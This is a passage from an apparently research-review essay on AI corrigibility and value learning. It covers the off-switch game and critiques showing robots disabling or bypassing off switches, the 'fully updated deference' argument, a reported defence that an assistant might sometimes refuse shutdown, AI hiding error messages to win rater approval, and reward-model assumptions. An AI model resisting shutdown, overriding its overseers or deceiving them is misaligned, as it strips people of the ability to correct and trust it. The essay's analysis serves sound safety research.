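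Disappointing results may still have mattered, because an organisation that had just found a reliable way to judge long arguments would have had a strong reason to continue, even at some expense. Notes from Ought's discussions in late 2019 and the unpublished results of the album-review trials would help to settle this. It would also help to know whether Christiano, who suggested one of the strategies for those trials, changed his mind about amplification after seeing the results.

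## Value learning: whether an uncertain machine lets itself be switched off

The main safety claim for value learning is more precise than the case for amplification, which researchers could argue about for years without agreeing on what would refute it. A group at Berkeley proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine that is unsure what a person wants will let that person switch it off. Critics could drop one assumption at a time and work out what the machine would do.

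The proof in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the assistance game, in which a machine serves a person whose goal only the person knows. The paper applies this game to Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might control intelligent machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with a fixed goal usually can't achieve it once it is off, so a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

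### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot can do something for a person. The person knows what the act is worth to them, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

A robot that doesn't wait does best by acting if the average value, E[U], is positive, and by switching itself off otherwise. That yields max(E[U], 0). If it waits for a person who judges perfectly, the act goes ahead only when U is positive, which yields E[max(U, 0)] on average. The value of waiting is the difference:

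E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This difference is never negative. For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The difference is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting yields 7 on average (9 − 2). Waiting yields 9, because the person allows the good act and stops the bad one. The robot gains 2 by leaving its off switch alone, even though it is 90% sure the act is good.

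The gain comes entirely from what the person knows. If the switch triggered at random half the time, waiting would yield only 3.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered that people make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. If the person in the worked example gives the wrong verdict with probability e, the good act contributes 9 − 9e and the bad one subtracts 2e, so waiting yields 9 − 11e. The robot does better by bypassing the person once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

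A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the act is good, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate, so the robot bypasses anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more favorable model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the person wrongly stops the good act 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 2% of the time, waiting still yields about 7.9. If those rates rise to 27% and 12%, waiting yields about 6.3, less than acting would, so the robot acts.

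Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Such a robot has a strong incentive to ask but chooses badly what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of acts it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

"The Off-Switch Game" (2016) also lists limits in its conclusion. The game lasts one round, and the paper does not study what happens when the robot's model is wrong. The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide. The two most serious objections that followed concern the wrong model and the other source of information, both of which the paper had already raised.

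### Errors the robot does not suspect

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out the consequences of a wrong model. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game. A corrigible machine lets its operators correct it or switch it off. MIRI supported the research.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky act is worth either 2 or −50, and the robot is uncertain which. In one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky act's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The faulty robot therefore prefers the risky act whatever θ is. It treats a person's order to shut down as evidence about θ, but no value of θ would make it stop. In 5% of games, the robot has the sign error and θ is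 1, and losing 50 in those games makes the average result negative however well the person plays.

The robot in this example is uncertain, as the theorem requires, but its uncertainty is about θ and does not cover the formula, which contains the mistake.

Carey then tried some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can recommend the safe act and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. That yields 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky act without passing the point where it must obey, it does so. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut itself down. A more careful scheme, which Stuart Armstrong had proposed in 2010, gives it a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down. The smallest advantage then determines whether it shuts down, and a robot that could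 reuse the shutdown button's parts would avoid the button.

Berkeley researchers led by Smitha Milli had already proposed a check for bad models. The robot follows orders for a while, tests whether its model predicts them, and obeys permanently if the model fails. Carey responded with a counterexample in which the robot cannot tell two actions apart. Because it treats them as one action, it predicts the person's choice perfectly and passes the test. It then always performs the worse of the two, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the better one.

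A shutdown button is needed when other safeguards have failed, so Carey thought it should not depend on the robot's whole model being right. He wanted a small, separately verified module that could override the rest of the system and that the robot would have no incentive to remove. He thought an assistance game could probably accommodate this, so he was asking the Berkeley group to modify its approach rather than abandon it.

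He later helped narrow the claim. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that if four conditions hold, an assistance-game robot shuts down when an attentive person would want it to. Two of these conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed. The conditions are demanding, but a designer can check whether a particular system comes close to meeting them.

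### When the robot has nothing left to learn

MIRI's own objection, known as fully updated deference, is about the other source of information. The blogger Scott Alexander explained it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with a robot that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, all equally likely. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, so the robot rules out blue paperclips. If it then picks one of the other two, or makes half of each, it can expect half of the possible value. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they want. Shutting down is better if people would achieve more than half of the possible value themselves.

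But the robot could also refuse to switch off, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. Unless studying people has serious drawbacks, this is better than all the other options. The argument applies even before the robot has learned anything, because it can foresee that staying on would let it learn which theory is right.

This would do little harm if people wanted one of the three things, but if they want none of them, everything the robot learns only helps it choose among wrong theories. It ends up making red paperclips with no reason to listen to anyone. The 2016 theorem doesn't rule this out, because its game has only one round and the robot can learn only by waiting.

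Stuart Russell replied that he thought the example in Alexander's account misunderstood the proposal, since a robot could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else. A robot that began with a wide range of possibilities would be cautious, ask permission and keep observing. He also pointed out that observing is itself an act, so if it might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line, the robot should propose it and wait. He saw no problem with observing that was certainly harmless. He added that even a robot whose learned goal was slightly wrong might leave people with 99.9% of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve without it.

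Yudkowsky answered that the robot can stop learning while it is still uncertain. It does so when it expects further information not to be worth the resources needed to get it, and then maximises the average over the remaining possibilities. He thought that any learning rule people now know how to write down would leave that average far from what they value. Even with a perfect rule, people would be unable to stop the machine, though they would have no need to.

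Alexander declined to judge between them. He thought they disagreed about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing would correct. Russell disputes that this would happen, but his reply doesn't show that a robot with such a model would accept being switched off, and Carey's faulty robot doesn't accept it. Russell's 99.9% figure also assumes that a small error in the goal does people little harm, but a goal could match people's own on almost every question and still rank a disastrous outcome highest.

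Shah, who had co-written a paper with Russell on the advantages of assistance games, gave a different defence. He doesn't mind if a good assistant sometimes refuses to switch off. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, the parents best aligned with the toddler do not kill themselves. He thinks people distrust a machine with a fixed goal because they expect to have got the goal wrong, whereas a properly designed assistant would take enormous care to get it right. If it had a billion years to improve the universe, it could reasonably spend a thousand of them learning one fact that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result.

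Shah's defence changes the aim of the off-switch game from a machine that people can stop to one that does what is good for them. Milli and her colleagues, including Russell, had made a related point in 2017. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, a machine that works out what an imperfectly rational person wants can serve that person better than one that follows instructions literally.

In response to Carey's problem, Shah concedes that nobody knows how to specify correctly how people's behaviour reveals their wishes, and that a slight mistake might be catastrophic. He isn't sure it would be, because there is plenty of evidence that people don't want to be murdered, and a robot would have to misread all of it. But by his own account, MIRI's argument was not the main reason that he, an important researcher, turned away from assistance games. He says instead that the method requires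 explicit probabilities over a vast range of possible goals, while modern AI systems are programs found by training. Training controls how such a program behaves on the training examples, not whether it reasons about human wishes in the way the theorem assumes.

### Repeated games and costly questions

Some of the clearest criticism came from researchers close to the Berkeley group, including Freedman, who had worked on assistance games with Shah and Russell. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave made small, realistic changes to the game.

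Freedman and Gleave first let the game run for 100 rounds and gave the robot two possible acts. The robot proposes one, and the person tells it to shut down. If the game had only one round, the robot would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing, and propose the other act in the next round. Freedman and Gleave repaired this by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down". The person says "wait" if the other act is worth trying, so the robot can infer from an order to shut down that it has nothing useful to offer.

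The repair assumes that the person can judge plans many rounds long, which people do badly. Freedman and Gleave suggested asking only about small, simple acts. But then the robot has to ask constantly. A household robot, for example, would have to ask permission to pick up each mug. In the worked example, waiting gains 2, so the robot acts without asking if the burden of the interruption on the person is greater than 2.

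A reader raised another difficulty with small steps, which is that people could approve every bit a capable AI sends over the internet without knowing what the message would do. The reader thought the main problem was that the robot had a wrong model of the person, because a robot that knew exactly how someone errs could allow for those errors. The person who replied agreed that this was a severe problem.

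Freedman and Gleave thought the method could still be useful. Their disobedient robots mostly paused or looked for more information, and seldom went ahead with the act the person had just rejected. They proposed treating corrigibility as a matter of degree rather than a guarantee, in the hope of still avoiding the worst outcomes.

### A philosopher's objections

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the guarantee does not hold for realistic machines. The theorem resembles a result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. Neth points out that this result fails for agents that cannot assign precise probabilities, and for agents that give extra weight to the worst case, since they may avoid information that could mislead them. Designers might want either feature. The result also requires agents to be certain that they will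 update their beliefs by the exact rules of probability, and no feasible computer can always follow those rules.

His other argument is that a robot may stop deferring to a person who makes mistakes. A robot called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average. Asking her first yields 40.5 if she always answers correctly, but 40.5 − 41ε if she answers wrongly with probability ε, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough will ignore the person.

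Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. If Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening to it, but he will book the hotel whatever she says. He would be worse off only if he committed to obeying her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already calculated when human error makes a robot act alone, so this part of the criticism extends their analysis. Neth adds that designers made robots uncertain about the goal because they could not write down the right one. If a robot obeys only when its starting probabilities are reasonable, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard. A referee suggested that the robot is right to ignore the human when she has probably made a mistake. Neth agrees that it may be, if its probabilities are sensible, but a robot with strange probabilities may be equally confident about a climate plan that permanently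 turns the sky orange.

Neth presented the paper at a CHAI workshop. He demands that anyone promising provably beneficial AI choose assumptions weak enough to fit real machines and strong enough to prove something useful. He doubts anyone yet knows enough about future AI to do this, but he does not oppose teaching machines as they go along.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion. In its model, a robot with a person who is not fully rational will disable its switch unless it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough to prevent this.

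### When the person and the robot see different things

The Berkeley group found another counterexample itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. Even when the person is perfectly rational, the robot sometimes does better by not asking.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

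| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. The person then does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and the average rises to 7/4.

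If the robot could report the type of code, the person could make every decision correctly and the average result would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot that can tell the person everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But partly improving the person's information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person can see only the first digit, the robot always asks permission. If the person can see the full version number, the robot runs one kind of code without permission, and the average result improves from 1 to 4/3.

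This may not be a failure, because the robot bypasses the person only when doing so produces a better result for the person. Garber and colleagues answer that the number the robot maximises may leave out some of what people care about. They thereby concede much of the critics' argument. They also narrow the original claim, since uncertainty about goals guarantees deference only if the person knows whatever the robot knows, or can learn it from the robot.

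Garber and colleagues cite Carey, Freedman and Gleave, and MIRI's argument. But their own game lasts one round, asking carries no penalty, and the robot and the person have identical payoffs. They leave longer games to future work, so they do not answer the problem of fully updated deference.

### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach. His robot has five goals in strict order of importance:

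1. wait for the person's decision;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

Nayebi scores each goal separately and weights the scores so that no success at the task can make up for bypassing the person. In the worked example, a robot that scores 100 for waiting and -100 for acting alone will wait even if the person decides by coin toss.

Nayebi proves that such a robot always waits in a single round, however irrational the person is and whatever either of them can see. The file-deletion problem need not do much harm, because his robot can send truthful messages, so it could report which code it has. He also proves that no single reward can make a robot meet the usual conditions for corrigibility in every setting, for instance when the robot can rewrite its own reward.

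This approach answers several of the objections by dropping the original idea that the robot defers because the person might know better. The robot instead defers because its designers reward deference, so its deference doesn't depend on its being uncertain. A sign error in the task reward, like the one in Carey's example, can't outweigh the reward for waiting, but a sign error in the reward for waiting could still stop the robot from deferring. That reward would therefore have to work as reliably as Carey's small verified module.

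How well an always-obedient robot behaves also depends on the person it obeys. Nayebi shows that a perfectly corrigible robot can still do harm on average. He rules this out by assuming that the person stops the robot whenever the available evidence indicates that its act would do more harm than shutting down, and that shutting down is itself harmless on average. The toddler in the car does not meet the first condition.

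Nayebi's extension to many rounds is much weaker than his single-round result. Its conditions can hold only if the robot values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The bound on the robot's chance of failing then grows more than ninefold with each additional round. Nayebi says the design is not ready for use in current language models and proposes learning the five scores from data as the next step.

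### Testing uncertainty in trained systems

Researchers could test the theory's numerical predictions. They could train a system on many versions of the worked example, vary how often the person errs, and see whether the system stops asking at an error rate of about 18%. That threshold should fall towards 2% as the system receives more evidence that the act is good. If the system's behaviour did not match these predictions, it would probably not be reasoning about human wishes as the theorem assumes, which is Shah's doubt about trained programs.

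A system that passed would still need a harder test, in which researchers plant an error it has no reason to suspect. They could reverse the sign of one part of the reward it learns from, or leave the true goal out of the possibilities it considers, and then order it to stop. They would compare it with a system trained on a fixed goal and with one that also earns a separate reward for stopping. Each should get many rounds, some other way of learning about people, and a chance to disable its switch. This would test the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky fairly directly. On Russell's view, a system that starts with a wide enough range of possibilities will stay cautious, while on Yudkowsky's it will become harder to stop as it learns.

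The overseer would have to intervene in the same way for every system. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a simulated agent called the child can disable an overseer called the mother. When its own task offered a high reward, the child frequently disabled a mother who stopped it, in all five training runs of each version. It almost never disabled one who corrected it.

The result with the planted error matters most, because an off switch is for when the designers have made a mistake. If uncertain systems stop more reliably than confident ones despite the error, uncertainty is a useful safeguard, and researchers can measure how much it adds to a separate reward for stopping. If they stop more reliably only when their model of people is correct, uncertainty will still prevent some ordinary mistakes, but designers will need another way to stop a machine that has misunderstood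 what people want.

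## Value learning: whether values can be inferred from behaviour

A robot in an assistance game needs a rule connecting people's behaviour to their goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine only watches the person act, needs one too.

Researchers record what someone does in a range of situations, assume a rule for how people choose given what they want, and search for the goal that would produce the recorded behaviour under that rule. The simplest rule is that people always take the best option. Another rule, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. It assumes that people take better options more often, with probabilities proportional to e^(βv), where v is an option's value and β is how reliably the person chooses. Under this rule, if someone takes tea on nine mornings out of ten and coffee on the other, and β is 1, tea must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to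 them than coffee.

If the aim is only to copy a skilled driver, inferring the wrong goal does little harm as long as the copy drives well. But an assistant that has to act on the inferred goal in new situations needs that goal to be right.

### Three explanations of one habit

Suppose someone always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| What tea and coffee are worth to the person | How the person chooses | What the person takes |
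|---|---|---|
| Tea +1, coffee −1 | Always the best option | Tea |
| Tea −1, coffee +1 | Always the worst option | Tea |
| Both 0 | Tea, out of habit | Tea |

All three explanations predict tea with certainty, so watching the person choose tea another thousand times doesn't change the explanations' relative odds. Changing the situation doesn't help either. If tea costs a pound, coffee is free and the person still takes tea, the second explanation becomes that the person wants coffee, likes losing money and still picks the worst option. The third becomes that the person takes tea out of habit even when it costs a pound. Asking the person fails for the same reason, because an answer is also behaviour, and someone who always chooses badly would choose the wrong answer too.

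A machine acting on the first explanation would serve tea, and one acting on the second would serve coffee. A machine that gave the two explanations equal probability would calculate that serving tea has an expected value of zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goal. Their one-line proof is that for any goal, there is a planner (a way of turning goals into actions) that ignores the goal and always produces the observed behaviour. They add that whatever a machine does after observing the behaviour, its loss under some goal that fits the evidence is at least half the worst possible loss.

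Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that preferring simple explanations, which can usually get researchers around impossibility results of this kind, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the tea lover into the self-defeating coffee lover takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. The fixed habit is among the shortest explanations because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, and this one does nothing else.

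They also argue that a sensible account of a real person would be much longer, because it would have to cover things like why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is only a conjecture, but the problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on it.

To exclude the coffee lover, researchers have to assume that people's choices tend to serve their goals. To exclude the habit, they have to assume that the person would choose differently if they wanted something else. Researchers can't get either assumption from behaviour, because both concern the link between goals and choices, and the machine observes only the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people constantly judge what others want and often agree.

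### Trying to learn people's mistakes

People make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that treats all mistakes as random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

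The researchers, all at Berkeley, wanted to know whether a machine could learn such biases from data instead of having someone list them. They accepted that the theorem made this impossible without further assumptions, and looked for weak ones. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The reversed goal still fitted the person's behaviour, so they also assumed either that the machine knows the person's goal in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

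The researchers tested the idea on simulated walkers in small grid worlds, where some squares carried rewards or penalties. The 12 walkers included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how each walker planned, then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goal.

| What the system assumed about the walker | Share of available reward |
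|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown bias, with goals known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown bias, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Unknown bias, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The system in the bottom row was nevertheless the best at predicting behaviour. When the walker was optimal, this system predicted 72% of its moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the system that started from a near-optimal planner. It did so despite having learned almost nothing about what the walker wanted, a failure that the theorem shows is possible.

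Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged by the results that relied on further assumptions. The neural network planned inaccurately, and they thought its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed a nearly optimal walker, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from an optimal walker but only 8.7% from one who chose noisily. They concluded that machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data. They did not test the method on people.

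A known bias can even make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one they prefer. A machine that accounts for the optimism can then infer which reward the person values more.

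### The cost of a slightly wrong assumption

If some assumption is unavoidable, it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard rules tolerate. Misjudging how noisily people choose is harmless. In the tea example, if β is 2 instead of 1, the gap between tea and coffee shrinks from 2.2 to 1.1, but tea still ranks higher.

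Their next results, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), were much worse. They measure the distance between two goals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the goals rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. They prove that any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can put the inferred goal about 0.5 from the true one. The discount rate is how much a reward loses in value for each step a person has to wait, and published estimates for people vary widely. An error about how actions affect the world can put the inferred goal just as far from the true one.

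For example, suppose a machine assumes that people value a reward one step away at 99% of its immediate value. It could add to its inferred goal a reward of 99 for entering a café and a penalty of 100 for leaving one step later. Under its assumption, these cancel exactly (99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0), so no behaviour is evidence against them. If the true figure is 98%, each visit is worth 1 by the person's own discounting (99 − 0.98 × 100 = 1). If both amounts were a million times larger, each visit would be worth a million, and visiting cafés would outweigh everything else in the inferred goal.

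A machine won't necessarily infer such a strange goal. Skalse and Abate prove that standard methods can't guarantee a good answer, not that these methods usually give a bad one. They suggest that ruling out some goals in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true goal isn't one of them. They extend the analysis in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and expect the results to cover most models of human choice.

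People may also choose well but see only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an AI that installs software and can hide error messages from the log a person reads. If the person takes a clean log as a good sign, their feedback rewards hiding errors. If the person is too suspicious of missing output, the AI learns to fill the log with unnecessary detail. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

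An AI can't always infer a person's values from their feedback, even if it models exactly what they see and believe. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the AI was set to hide errors. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely and rates the result 5, the AI can infer only that the values they assign to the two cases average 5. They might value both at 5, or they might value an honest installation at −990 and one that hides errors at 1,000.

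Lang and colleagues also show, more hopefully, that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors about what the person believes cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred goal. In three of four simulated cases, accounting for the person's limited view turned a bad policy into the best one, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck. Russell and Anca Dragan, who both helped develop the assistance game, co-wrote the paper. Like Shah's group and Skalse and Abate, Lang and colleagues cite the theorem and accept that it applies. Academic researchers in the field have largely narrowed their claims, and now study which assumptions are enough to infer values and how wrong those assumptions can be.

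### What the laboratories assume

AI companies usually rely on reward modelling, in which they ask people to compare outputs instead of observing their everyday behaviour. The theorem still applies, because a comparison is also behaviour. A rater who prefers the second output but always reports the opposite of their preference gives the same data as one who prefers the first and reports it accurately.

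Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the rule of choice. Contractors for OpenAI and DeepMind watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better one. If the clips have total rewards r₁ and r₂, the model assumes that people pick the first with probability

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

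Under the Bradley-Terry rule, which resembles the system for rating chess players, raters should prefer a clip worth 2 more than its rival about 88% of the time. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This lowers the figure to about 84%. The rule doesn't account for errors that most raters make in the same direction.

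The 2017 paper appeared six months before the theorem, but its authors already knew of the problem. Shah and colleagues cite a 2015 essay by Christiano, "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", alongside the theorem for the same point. Armstrong and Mindermann thank three of the paper's authors, Christiano, Leike and Shane Legg, in their acknowledgements.

DeepMind's 2018 plan for recursive reward modelling cites the theorem as one of the shortcomings of inverse reinforcement learning, which Leike and colleagues regard as one kind of reward modelling. Their plan depends on an explicit assumption that a machine can learn what users intend "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They think this is reasonable because most people learn what others intend, and because machine learning handles other vague concepts well, such as what distinguishes a cat from a dog, when it has enough labelled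 examples.

That makes the claim conditional, which is a mild form of narrowing, but it does little to answer the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people can work out what others want, and attribute this to assumptions that people already share. A network learns to recognise cats because someone supplies the right label, but the only labels available for what a rater really wants are what the rater says or does. Treating the rater's answer as the right label is a normative assumption, though a sensible one when the rater is judging a two-second clip of a robot.

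By 2022 the companies were using the same approach on language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's rankings of model outputs. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that training on human preferences improved the performance of Anthropic's models on almost all of its standard language tests. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic collected the data by paying workers to choose the more helpful of two responses for one set and the more harmless for another.

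These results show that the method gives people more of what they choose, but not whether their choices reflect what they want, because people's choices are both the training signal and the main test. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, acknowledges that using the Bradley-Terry rule without knowing people's systematic biases could lead to poor inferences, and leaves a better model of those biases to future work.

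### Assistance games on a larger scale

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems, most with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. The assistant predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then searches for the most useful action.

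The assistant worked well with real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. A human expert scored 4.0, and an assistant trained only to imitate the expert scored 1.7. If the assistant built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

The researchers, who again included Russell and Dragan, also compared several models of how people build. Two models that assumed people choose almost optimally predicted real actions very badly and finished houses much faster than people do. Models trained on recordings of five people did far better. For the study, the researchers chose an assistant that had trained with a model combining these recordings with some planning.

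This is progress on the choice rule, and it shows that assistance games are practical for larger problems. But it doesn't overcome the theorem, because the researchers already knew the goal. They had shown each of the five people a transparent blueprint of the house to build, which they couldn't do for what a person wants from a career or a government. They only had to learn how people pursue a known goal, which is the easier problem that Shah's group solved by assuming known goals in some tasks.

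Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing the same for language models. One model would play a person who has a written task, the assistant would have to discover the task through conversation, and another model would judge whether it succeeded. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated person, because the judge knows the task. The method would still depend on how closely the simulated person resembles a real one, and on whether the written tasks cover what people care about.

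*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses the separate question of how to learn assistance games with a guarantee of the best joint play. It describes the Minecraft method as successful in practice but says no one had shown how to do this. Such a guarantee would strengthen the theory without showing that real people play as it assumes.

### The case for carrying on

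Defenders of value learning can reply that the theorem proves very little about machines anyone would build. Learning anything from data requires some assumptions, and the ones needed here are mild. Almost everyone would bet at least a thousand to one that the tea drinker likes tea. Behaviour can't improve those odds, but they are already high enough. In Shah's experiment, starting from a near-optimal planner raised the result from 2.6% to 86.4%, even though many of the walkers were biased. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call their result "no reason for despair", and hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

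Some direct evidence also supports this view. The 2017 experiments used games and robot tasks with known scores, and raters were told the aim in a sentence or two. Between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks. In a later set of nine Atari games that Leike and colleagues discuss, the learned reward followed the true score closely in some, such as Beamrider and Hero, but poorly in others, such as Breakout and Private Eye.

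I find the defence convincing against the reversed goal and the empty habit. It is weaker when people repeatedly make the same mistake, as with deadlines, or judge work they can't fully see. The assumption that people are mostly sensible isn't enough to identify which of their choices are mistakes.

To test the defence, researchers need to know the goal independently. Checking how well a reward model predicts new comparisons would not be enough, because Shah's best predictor recovered almost none of the goal. Researchers could assign a goal, as Laidlaw's group did, and pay people according to how well the result meets it. Some raters would see everything the AI did, while others would see only a log or have to decide in a hurry. The researchers would train a reward model on each group's answers with the standard rule, train an AI on each model, and score the AIs on the assigned goal. As a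 control, they would replace the systematic errors with an equal number of random ones.

The simple rule is good enough for tasks of that kind if systematic errors in 5% of comparisons lose about 5% of the available reward and errors in 10% lose about 10%, but not if errors in 5% lose half the reward. The researchers should repeat the test with more capable AIs, since a loss that stays small under light training may grow as the AI gets better at exploiting the reward model.

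Assigned goals are simpler than people's own goals. To study people's own goals, researchers could compare people's first ratings with the ratings they give after seeing all the consequences. But the researchers would be assuming that the later ratings are closer to what people want, and behaviour can't confirm that.

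## How criticism passed between theorists and experimenters

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem spread through published papers. Shah's group addressed it in 2019, Skalse and Abate in 2022, and Lang and colleagues in 2024, and each asked which assumptions would avoid its conclusion. Criticism spreads slowly through formal papers, but anyone who rejects a theorem has to say which premise is wrong, and citations make the theorem's influence easy to trace.

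Criticism passed faster within teams that did both theory and experiments. At OpenAI, Barnes could not refute her own bad argument in a practice debate, which led her and Christiano to narrow their claims for the method within the year.

The effect of forum comments is harder to trace. The 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper has a more cautious abstract, but Barnes's complaint about the title may not have been the reason. Written dialogues, such as Yudkowsky and Christiano's in 2018, left even less trace.

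### The prize for probable problems

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano also offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to alignment, which centred on amplification, was doomed. Entrants had until 20 April to post a link and could submit work they had already published. Christiano reserved the right to pick the winners himself and did not promise that his decisions would be defensible.

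He already knew of plenty of possible problems, so he wanted critics to find one, try the natural repairs and show that those repairs systematically fail. He suggested several places to look. Some parts of human thinking might be both too big for an AI to learn safely from a person and impossible to split up. Amplification might magnify certain errors. Corrigibility might turn out to be incoherent, or too hard to learn. He let critics assume strange situations and adversaries, because he wanted a method that would work under extremely pessimistic assumptions.

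Wei Dai won $5,000 for a post on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces and for the discussion around it. William Saunders won $2,000 for explaining a constraint on the design that would make people less optimistic about the design. Christiano considered Saunders's explanation a clarification rather than a new objection.

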